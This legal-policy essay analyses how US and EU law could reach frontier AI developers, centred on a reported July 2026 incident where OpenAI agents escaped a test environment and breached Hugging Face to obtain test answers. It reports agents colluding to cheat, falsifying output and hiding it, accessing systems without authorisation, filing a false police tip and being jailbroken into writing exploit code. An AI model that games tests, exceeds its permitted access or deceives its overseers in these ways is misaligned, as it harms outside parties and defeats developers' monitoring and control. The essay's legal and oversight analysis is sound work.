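The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety. Under *Brunswick*, his clients could not sue over that fear, but they might be able to sue over a less useful chatbot. A neighbour who thinks the same companies are moving too fast has no antitrust injury.

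### Rights that need no further harm

Some privacy laws let people sue over the violation itself. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. If a company doesn't, the person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court let the claim proceed even though nobody had misused the print.

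Private suits can change a product. In 2022 the face-recognition company Clearview AI settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses across the United States. Texas has a similar statute, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The state brought its first case in 2022, more than a decade after the law took effect, and later obtained $1.4 billion from Meta. This suggests that a determined official can achieve more than private plaintiffs, but no one else could enforce the Texas law in the years before the state acted.

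For frontier models, a legislature could copy the Illinois design and let any resident sue a developer that skipped a required safety test. Federal courts would probably dismiss most of these suits for lack of standing under *TransUnion*, but state courts set their own rules on standing. California's SB 53 instead leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

Articles 77 to 79 of the GDPR give people rights to complain and to sue. A person can take a data-protection authority to court if it does not deal with their complaint or does not report on it within three months, and Article 82 lets people claim compensation from a company that violates the regulation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a violation alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. Later that year, in a case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, it held that a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data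 can itself count as damage. In *TransUnion*, the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself to sue for damages, though it left open whether emotional distress about that risk could be.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a nonprofit to bring complaints and lawsuits for them, and member states may let nonprofits act without that authorisation. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v. vzbv* (2022), the Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer federation could sue without naming any person whose rights Meta had violated.

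In May 2025 the consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a consumer group, used German law to ask a court in Cologne to bar Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused the request a few days before the training was due to begin, finding on a preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts. The group could sue before anyone had been injured, and it would have won if the court had taken a different view of the data.

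### Complaints under the AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or company with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market-surveillance authority, even if they are neither a victim nor a user. But the authority owes the complainant much less than a data-protection or competition authority would.

| Complaint | Who can make it | What the authority owes | If the authority does nothing |
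|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 77 | A person whose data are at issue | An investigation to a suitable extent, and news within three months | The person can go to court |
| EU competition law | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Reasons for rejecting the complaint | The complainant can challenge the rejection in court |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation | To take the complaint into account | The Act provides no remedy |
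| AI Act, Article 89 | A company that builds on the model | The Act sets no deadline and requires no decision | The Act provides no remedy |

National authorities receive complaints under Article 85, but they do not supervise general-purpose models. Complaints about those models fall under Article 89, which lets "downstream providers" file them. These are companies that build their own systems on someone else's model. Their complaint has to identify the model's provider, set out the facts and explain which rule the provider broke. A downstream provider may know a good deal about the model's faults, but it depends on the developer for its product, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet. A biologist who discovers that a model gives dangerous help can write to the AI Office like anyone else, but has no formal right to complain.

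Consumer groups may have a better route. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU's 2020 Representative Actions Directive. That directive lets approved organisations ask a national court to stop a violation that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. They do not have to prove that anyone has suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. If a developer released a model without the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, a consumer group could argue that this may harm consumers.

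The developer's best reply is Article 88, which gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The consumer group could answer that a private suit is not public enforcement, and that legislators could have excluded those rules when they extended the directive to cover the Act. That answer is reasonable, but a national court would probably refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a ruling could take more than a year.

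### Product liability after an injury

People hurt by a product usually sue under product-liability law, the private counterpart of product-safety regulation. Their injury gives them standing, and if an injured person dies, the family can sue. The main dispute in American cases about chatbots is whether the claim concerns a product or only information.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses them as a technical tool, much like a compass.

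In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court refused to treat an algorithm as a product. A mother sued over her son's murder by a man New Jersey had released after using a risk-scoring tool. The court said the tool was neither tangible nor distributed commercially, and that its guidance resembled ideas and information. Judges have since looked at individual features instead. In the large federal case over teenage social media use, a California judge ruled in 2023 that missing parental controls and similar design choices could support product liability claims. The 2025 Character.AI ruling similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas in its output. That case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

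These later decisions are more convincing when applied to a chatbot. It answers the user's own questions and can carry out tasks, so it is closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia. But a claim based on the pathogen recipe itself, rather than on the lack of a filter, would still look too much like *Winter*.

EU Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, explicitly including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules it replaces. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data.

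Several of its rules would help with frontier risk:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A developer cannot reduce its liability to the victim because a third party, such as a terrorist, also contributed to the harm.

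The developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can exclude this defence and the developer's own published warnings about biological misuse would undermine it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Its recitals also exclude information as such, so European judges may also have to decide whether a claim concerns information, such as a recipe, or the product itself, such as its filters. The directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so it is poorly suited to accidents during internal testing. The Commission had proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

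Product-liability rules in both legal systems offer little to people who have not yet been hurt. In California, people who want a court order before a disaster have therefore turned to the Unfair Competition Law.

### Lost money or property in California

Before 2004 almost anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used this to demand settlements from car repair shops and other small businesses over trivial violations, so voters passed Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. She can get an injunction or her money back, but not damages or civil penalties.

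Customers can meet this test fairly easily. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that a man who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. AI subscribers can also point to what they paid. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* covers a proposed class action over how much use Anthropic's most expensive Claude plans offered. A federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading". A customer who paid for a model because of a false claim about biology tests would have a similar case, but a bystander who had bought nothing would not, unless the model's misuse had already caused her a loss.

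Public prosecutors do not have to show any loss to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General and several district attorneys used this authority to sue Pacific Magazine Billing, a magazine-subscription business, on behalf of the people of the state. The law can also be used to enforce other statutes. California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, has no enforcement section. LawAI, a legal research group, expects it to be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion.

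Nonprofits may be able to sue over staff time they spent responding to a company's conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court ruled that this counted as lost money or property, provided the association was pursuing an existing mission and did not spend the time preparing the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), saying that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". A nonprofit with this kind of injury is therefore better off suing in a California state court.

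### The suit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order barring all five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

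Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two concern research: AI that recursively improves itself, and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

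Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The incidents it describes include an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report that another agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

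The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California normally lets a private party sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury that the general public has not. But the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff who has lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law, so the nonprofits can try to count staff time as that loss instead of showing a special injury.

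Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models. This argument closely follows *Aetna*. The defendants will probably answer that a group founded to work on AI risk loses nothing by doing that work. That objection is weaker against Public Citizen, which also campaigns on medicines, trade and other issues. One plaintiff with standing is usually enough for a case to proceed. The nonprofits also have to show that each defendant caused some of the diversion. This may be hardest to show for Meta, because the incidents described at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

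Moving the case to federal court would not necessarily help the companies. Defendants generally cannot move a case there solely because the parties are from different states if one of the defendants is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and several of these companies have their headquarters in California. If they found another ground for removal and the federal judge decided that the nonprofits lacked standing, the judge would have to send the case back to San Francisco rather than dismiss it.

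Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* is about whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens, and its headline quotes lawyers advising "Not So Fast". Standing may be the easier part of the nonprofits' case against five AI companies. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the injunction will be considerably harder to win. He objects that the nonprofits treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Aircraft and medicines are not fully predictable either, and regulators allow them because companies can test for the risks and limit them.

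His comparison is only partly fair, since aircraft and medicines, unlike frontier models, need approval before sale. But the order would be difficult to apply. If a new model were better at mathematics but no better at biology, the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". The order would also block a more capable model even if it were safer than the one it replaced. California judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, and a freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers gives them reason to do so. The incidents that have already happened would much more easily justify a narrower order, such as a ban on running cyberattack tests with a connection to the open internet.

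Meta declined to comment on the suit, the other defendants did not immediately respond to reporters, and none had filed an answer in court by November 13. OpenAI's reply to Florida suggests one defence. In September the state asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It could argue that the pause makes an injunction unnecessary. Courts are usually sceptical of this argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over.

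## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. During the test, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and reports that the models also compromised part of its own research network.

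The Hugging Face breach caused a small but actual harm, whereas the pathogen example involved an enormous harm that might never happen. Nobody was hurt in the breach, but the models took some credentials and a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face had to clean up its systems.

Most of the attack came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The other model known to have taken part was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, two days before the attack peaked.

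Three outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had been helping one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, so outsiders still depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of whether it took reasonable precautions.

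OpenAI had warning signs weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

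### Was it a "serious incident" under the AI Act?

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

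- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, such as software that controls a machine, and then reused it for general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The distinction matters little here, because a model that can run programs and act on other computers is a system on any sensible reading.

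The four results are a bigger obstacle. Nobody was injured, and Hugging Face recovered, so the disruption was not irreversible even if its platform counted as critical infrastructure. "Property" may mean only physical objects. The EU's 2024 product-liability directive lists damage to property separately from the destruction or corruption of data, which suggests that legislators don't normally treat data as property. The AI Office could argue that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property as part of the right to property, but it would still have to show that copying a limited amount of data did serious harm.

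The fundamental-rights category fits better if the private data included personal data, because the GDPR protects a fundamental right. OpenAI's description of the data is too general to show whether any of it was personal.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of four results. Under the guidelines, the break-in clearly qualifies. It would qualify even if the Commission meant only attacks on the developer, because the models also attacked OpenAI's network. But guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, and a provider could argue that the Commission can't add to the list.

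OpenAI can't easily make that argument because it has signed the Code of Practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Counting from July 20, the five-day deadline would have been July 25.

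OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. It also reported a separate incident in which its agents had taken over a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm. But it filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Reporting has fairly few drawbacks for a company under these rules. The Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But when the duty to report is this unclear, the company largely decides which incidents to report formally to the AI Office.

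### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

Even if the breach was a serious incident, OpenAI can argue that Article 55 did not apply to the model mainly responsible. On a literal reading, the Act's duties begin only once a model is on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes earlier testing. OpenAI never released that model, a prototype, so about 95% of the activity would fall outside the Act.

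This defence is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on the market during the worst of the attack. From July 9, OpenAI had Article 55 duties for GPT-5.6 Sol, including when it tested the model internally. The definition of a serious incident includes those that lead to harm "indirectly", so a small contribution could be enough. OpenAI would reply that the prototype drove the main break-in and that GPT-5.6 Sol's part was too minor to count as serious. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

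The reporting duty may therefore have depended on the coincidental timing of GPT-5.6's general release. The US government had already held up the release in June, and if it had done so for two more weeks, the literal reading might have excluded the whole incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI was required to report this breach but that developers may not have to report future ones.

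A purposive reading asks what the duties are for. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale or use, and the Act's recitals recognise that these risks can arise throughout a model's life. It would be odd to require a developer to manage the risks of development and then ignore an accident during development. There are more technical arguments too:

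- The Commission's guidelines treat whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same run, the prototype might count as a version of a model on the market. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, which leaves the question open.
- Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes only if people's rights are not affected. If the agents took personal data, that condition fails.
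- Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had planned for the models to stay inside.

The literal reading is stronger for the prototype by itself. EU judges consider a law's purpose, but they are reluctant to approve a fine for conduct that the text appears to exclude. The purposive reading works better as an argument about the company. OpenAI already sold models with systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that a provider can't claim to manage the risks of those models while it tests them beside a more dangerous one on the same badly protected network.

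The Commission seems to be considering a case of this kind. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It included Anthropic because one of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

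A case about risk assessment would avoid the argument over what counts as a serious incident, but it would have other problems. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026, after the breach. OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for conduct before that date, so the Commission would do better to concentrate on how the company managed its risks afterwards. The Commission has also asked whether the models hit any organisation based in the EU, presumably because systemic risk under the Act means an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris.

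### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, by contrast, covered the prototype from the beginning, because it applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. According to Counsel Stack, the incident report form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. But the breach may not have been harmful enough to report.

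The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
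4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, which rules them out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds each element of the fourth uncertain. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. They thought the second element was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not whether a model would attack a real company. They considered the last element the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

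Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The decision was probably closer than he made it sound. Sixteen days later, the outside investigators reported that more than 7% of the agent transcripts they examined contained output that agents had deliberately falsified, though the examples they saw were easy-to-notice tests. Agents had also looked for other ways to hide their cheating. This is decent evidence of deceptive techniques, although the investigators added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

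The case for the last element is also stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The models did both. They did not cause damage on that scale, but the fourth category requires only increased risk. A cautious lawyer would have filed a report. But since the office that receives the reports has said publicly that this breach did not qualify, the next developer will have a good excuse not to file one.

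The state might not have learned much from a compulsory report. The report only has to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were far more detailed.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revives the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he vetoed in 2024. Two months later his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

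The statute defines a critical safety incident, so the governor can't widen the definition by order; the legislature would have to amend it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published the same day as the governor's order, recommends adding near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the definition by rule, so that developers report events that are surprising or reveal a security failure, even if no one can yet prove that the events involved deception or increased the risk of a catastrophe.

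Developers can reasonably object that models misbehave in tests all the time, and that a broad definition would overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting developers report less urgent events periodically. That seems right for ordinary cheating on a test, but developers should report an attack on another company without waiting for a quarterly summary.

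### What the older laws could do

The breach would give the FTC a better unfairness case than any pathogen scenario. The injury has already happened, so the agency would not have to argue about whether it was "likely", and Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided it. The FTC could target a narrow practice, running hacking tests without adequate isolation. The benefits of the tests would do little to justify that practice, because better isolation would preserve most of them. The case would also be stronger than the one against the Wyndham hotel group, because OpenAI's own models did the hacking, after warning signs in May and June.

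OpenAI's best defense would be that a single corporate victim does not count as "consumers". The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, and *Neovi* protects people who never dealt with the defendant, but Hugging Face is neither small nor an ordinary member of the public. The FTC would therefore want to show that the breach also injured the people whose data or accounts were involved. If the FTC won, it could obtain an order naming specific precautions, such as requiring staff to stop a test when an agent reaches the internet without permission. Such an order would be precise enough to avoid being vacated as the LabMD order was, and it would apply to unreleased models. It would not include a fine for a first violation.

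A deception case would depend on what OpenAI had promised about its test environments, as part of California's November suit does.

Competition authorities have little basis for acting on the breach. OpenAI's models took data from another AI company, but the theft did not exclude Hugging Face from a market, and it involved no merger or agreement.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to report a personal data breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the breach involved European users' data, the clearest duty fell on Hugging Face, the victim. It is less clear whether OpenAI had any duties. The GDPR puts most obligations on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to process the data, and OpenAI could argue that it decided neither because its agents acted against its wishes. A data-protection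 authority would probably reply that OpenAI chose to run the agents and kept whatever they brought back. The authority could then order OpenAI to delete the data and fine it for poor security. Neither measure would make the models less able to break into another company, although a large enough fine might persuade OpenAI to build a better test environment.

### Computer crime without a criminal

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) fits what the models did more closely than any of these laws. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The models used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and copied data. OpenAI published one agent's written reasoning about the attack, which included the words "This is arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that and carried on, a prosecutor would need little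 further proof of intent.

But a model is not a person the law can punish, and a company normally commits a crime through its employees. No OpenAI employee is known to have intended the break-in, and the company had tried to keep the models off the internet. The CFAA has a lesser offence for causing damage unintentionally, but even that requires intentional access.

A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's staff were wilfully blind to what was happening. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test criminal courts also use, the Supreme Court held that wilfully blind defendants must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The staff who received the June alert looked into it and made the wrong decision, which is closer to carelessness. A developer that repeated the test now with the same weaknesses would be in a worse position, though a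 jury would still have to find that someone there intended the access.

The CFAA also has a private right of action. A victim whose losses reach $5,000 within a year can seek damages and an injunction, and the cost of responding to the attack counts towards that sum. Hugging Face would easily meet this threshold, and its injury would clearly give it standing. It could seek an injunction covering OpenAI's test environment without waiting for a regulator. But it would still have to prove a violation of the statute, which raises the same problem of intent. A negligence claim does not require intent, but American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract covering the matter.

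European law has a similar gap. Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems makes a company liable if its poor supervision allowed "a person under its authority" to commit an offence for its benefit. A prosecutor could probably show poor supervision, but not that a person had committed the attack.

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil argues for three changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do. One way to close the gap would be to treat an agent's intrusion as the act of the company that runs it. This would be too harsh as a criminal rule, because the CFAA carries prison sentences and millions of ordinary customers now run agents too. A civil rule limited to developers' own tests would be much easier to defend, since the developer chooses the test, the safeguards and the network, and the victim has no say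 in them.

### The October demand that every developer report

On October 9, 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Anthropic had just told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. Another of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The task force called reporting "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement.

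The statement named no statute, penalty or means of enforcement. American officials can't impose a legal duty on private companies just by announcing it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A demand for reports is far milder than seizing a steel mill, but it also needs a legal basis.

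The only source the task force mentioned was a memorandum of understanding with America's leading developers. This was probably the Accord on Super Intelligence, which *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes as involving six companies. Such memoranda are usually not enforceable in court, and this one could not bind developers that had not signed it, although the demand was addressed to all developers.

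Section 705 of the Defense Production Act could give the administration a better basis. It lets the president require companies to supply information needed for national defence, and refusal is a crime. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the act to require reports on the training and testing of the largest models. The government could make a respectable case that escaped hacking agents concern national defence. The 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents would help less, because it requires reports from the organisation that was attacked.

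A week later, three federal agencies published a much more careful definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that their guidance covers any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. The July breach would easily qualify, and would have done so even if OpenAI had caught the models before they left its network. The guidance is voluntary, however, and Washington's demand, which sounds compulsory, does not define an incident.

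A requirement to report "immediately" is also less demanding than it sounds, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic's model sent the false murder tip in July, and the company found it in late September. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that it was the source of the attack. A reporting law would also need to require adequate monitoring, because otherwise the developers that monitored least would have the fewest incidents to report.

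By November, officials from the task force had recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Hoefer sees why this is tempting, because a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor also wants to know. GovAI's brief likewise recommends trying out safe harbours for early reporting. But a broad safe harbour could protect the evidence that the FTC or a state would need to prove that a developer had lied about its safeguards. A narrower rule could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports promptly and still let authorities act on what it did.

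### Who could act on the breach

| Law | Who had to be told | Who could investigate | Who could order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The AI Office, probably, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part | The AI Office | The European Commission, most clearly for models on the market |
| SB 53 | Nobody, according to the state's emergency office | California's attorney general | Nobody; the penalty is a fine |
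| FTC Act | Nobody | The FTC | The FTC after an administrative case, or a federal judge |
| California consumer and nuisance law | Nobody | California's attorney general | A state judge |
| Competition law | Nobody | A competition authority, if it suspected harm to competition | Nobody on these facts |
| GDPR | The data-protection authority within 72 hours, if personal data were at risk | The data-protection authority | The same authority, over the handling of personal data |
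| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Nobody | The FBI and the Justice Department | A federal judge, if Hugging Face sued and proved intent |
| October 2026 demand | The federal government and those affected, but without a clear legal duty | Only agencies that already had the power | Nobody |

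## The export-control order against Anthropic's models

A month before the Hugging Face breach, the US Commerce Department forced two frontier models offline worldwide in one evening. It relied on export-control law, whose purpose is national security, so the order falls outside the four framings compared so far. The department only had to decide that the models might give foreigners something dangerous. It did not need a judge's approval first, and it did not have to show that the developer, Anthropic, had lied, injured a customer or broken a safety rule.

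### How the models went offline and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

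An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

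On June 26 Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and would let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

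On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated. Legion makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, and it had lost access to Fable 5 because it employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion could easily show an injury, since it had a contract to use the product it lost. People whom a model endangers but hasn't harmed usually can't, so courts are more likely to hear claims that an order was too strict than claims that the government should have issued one. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

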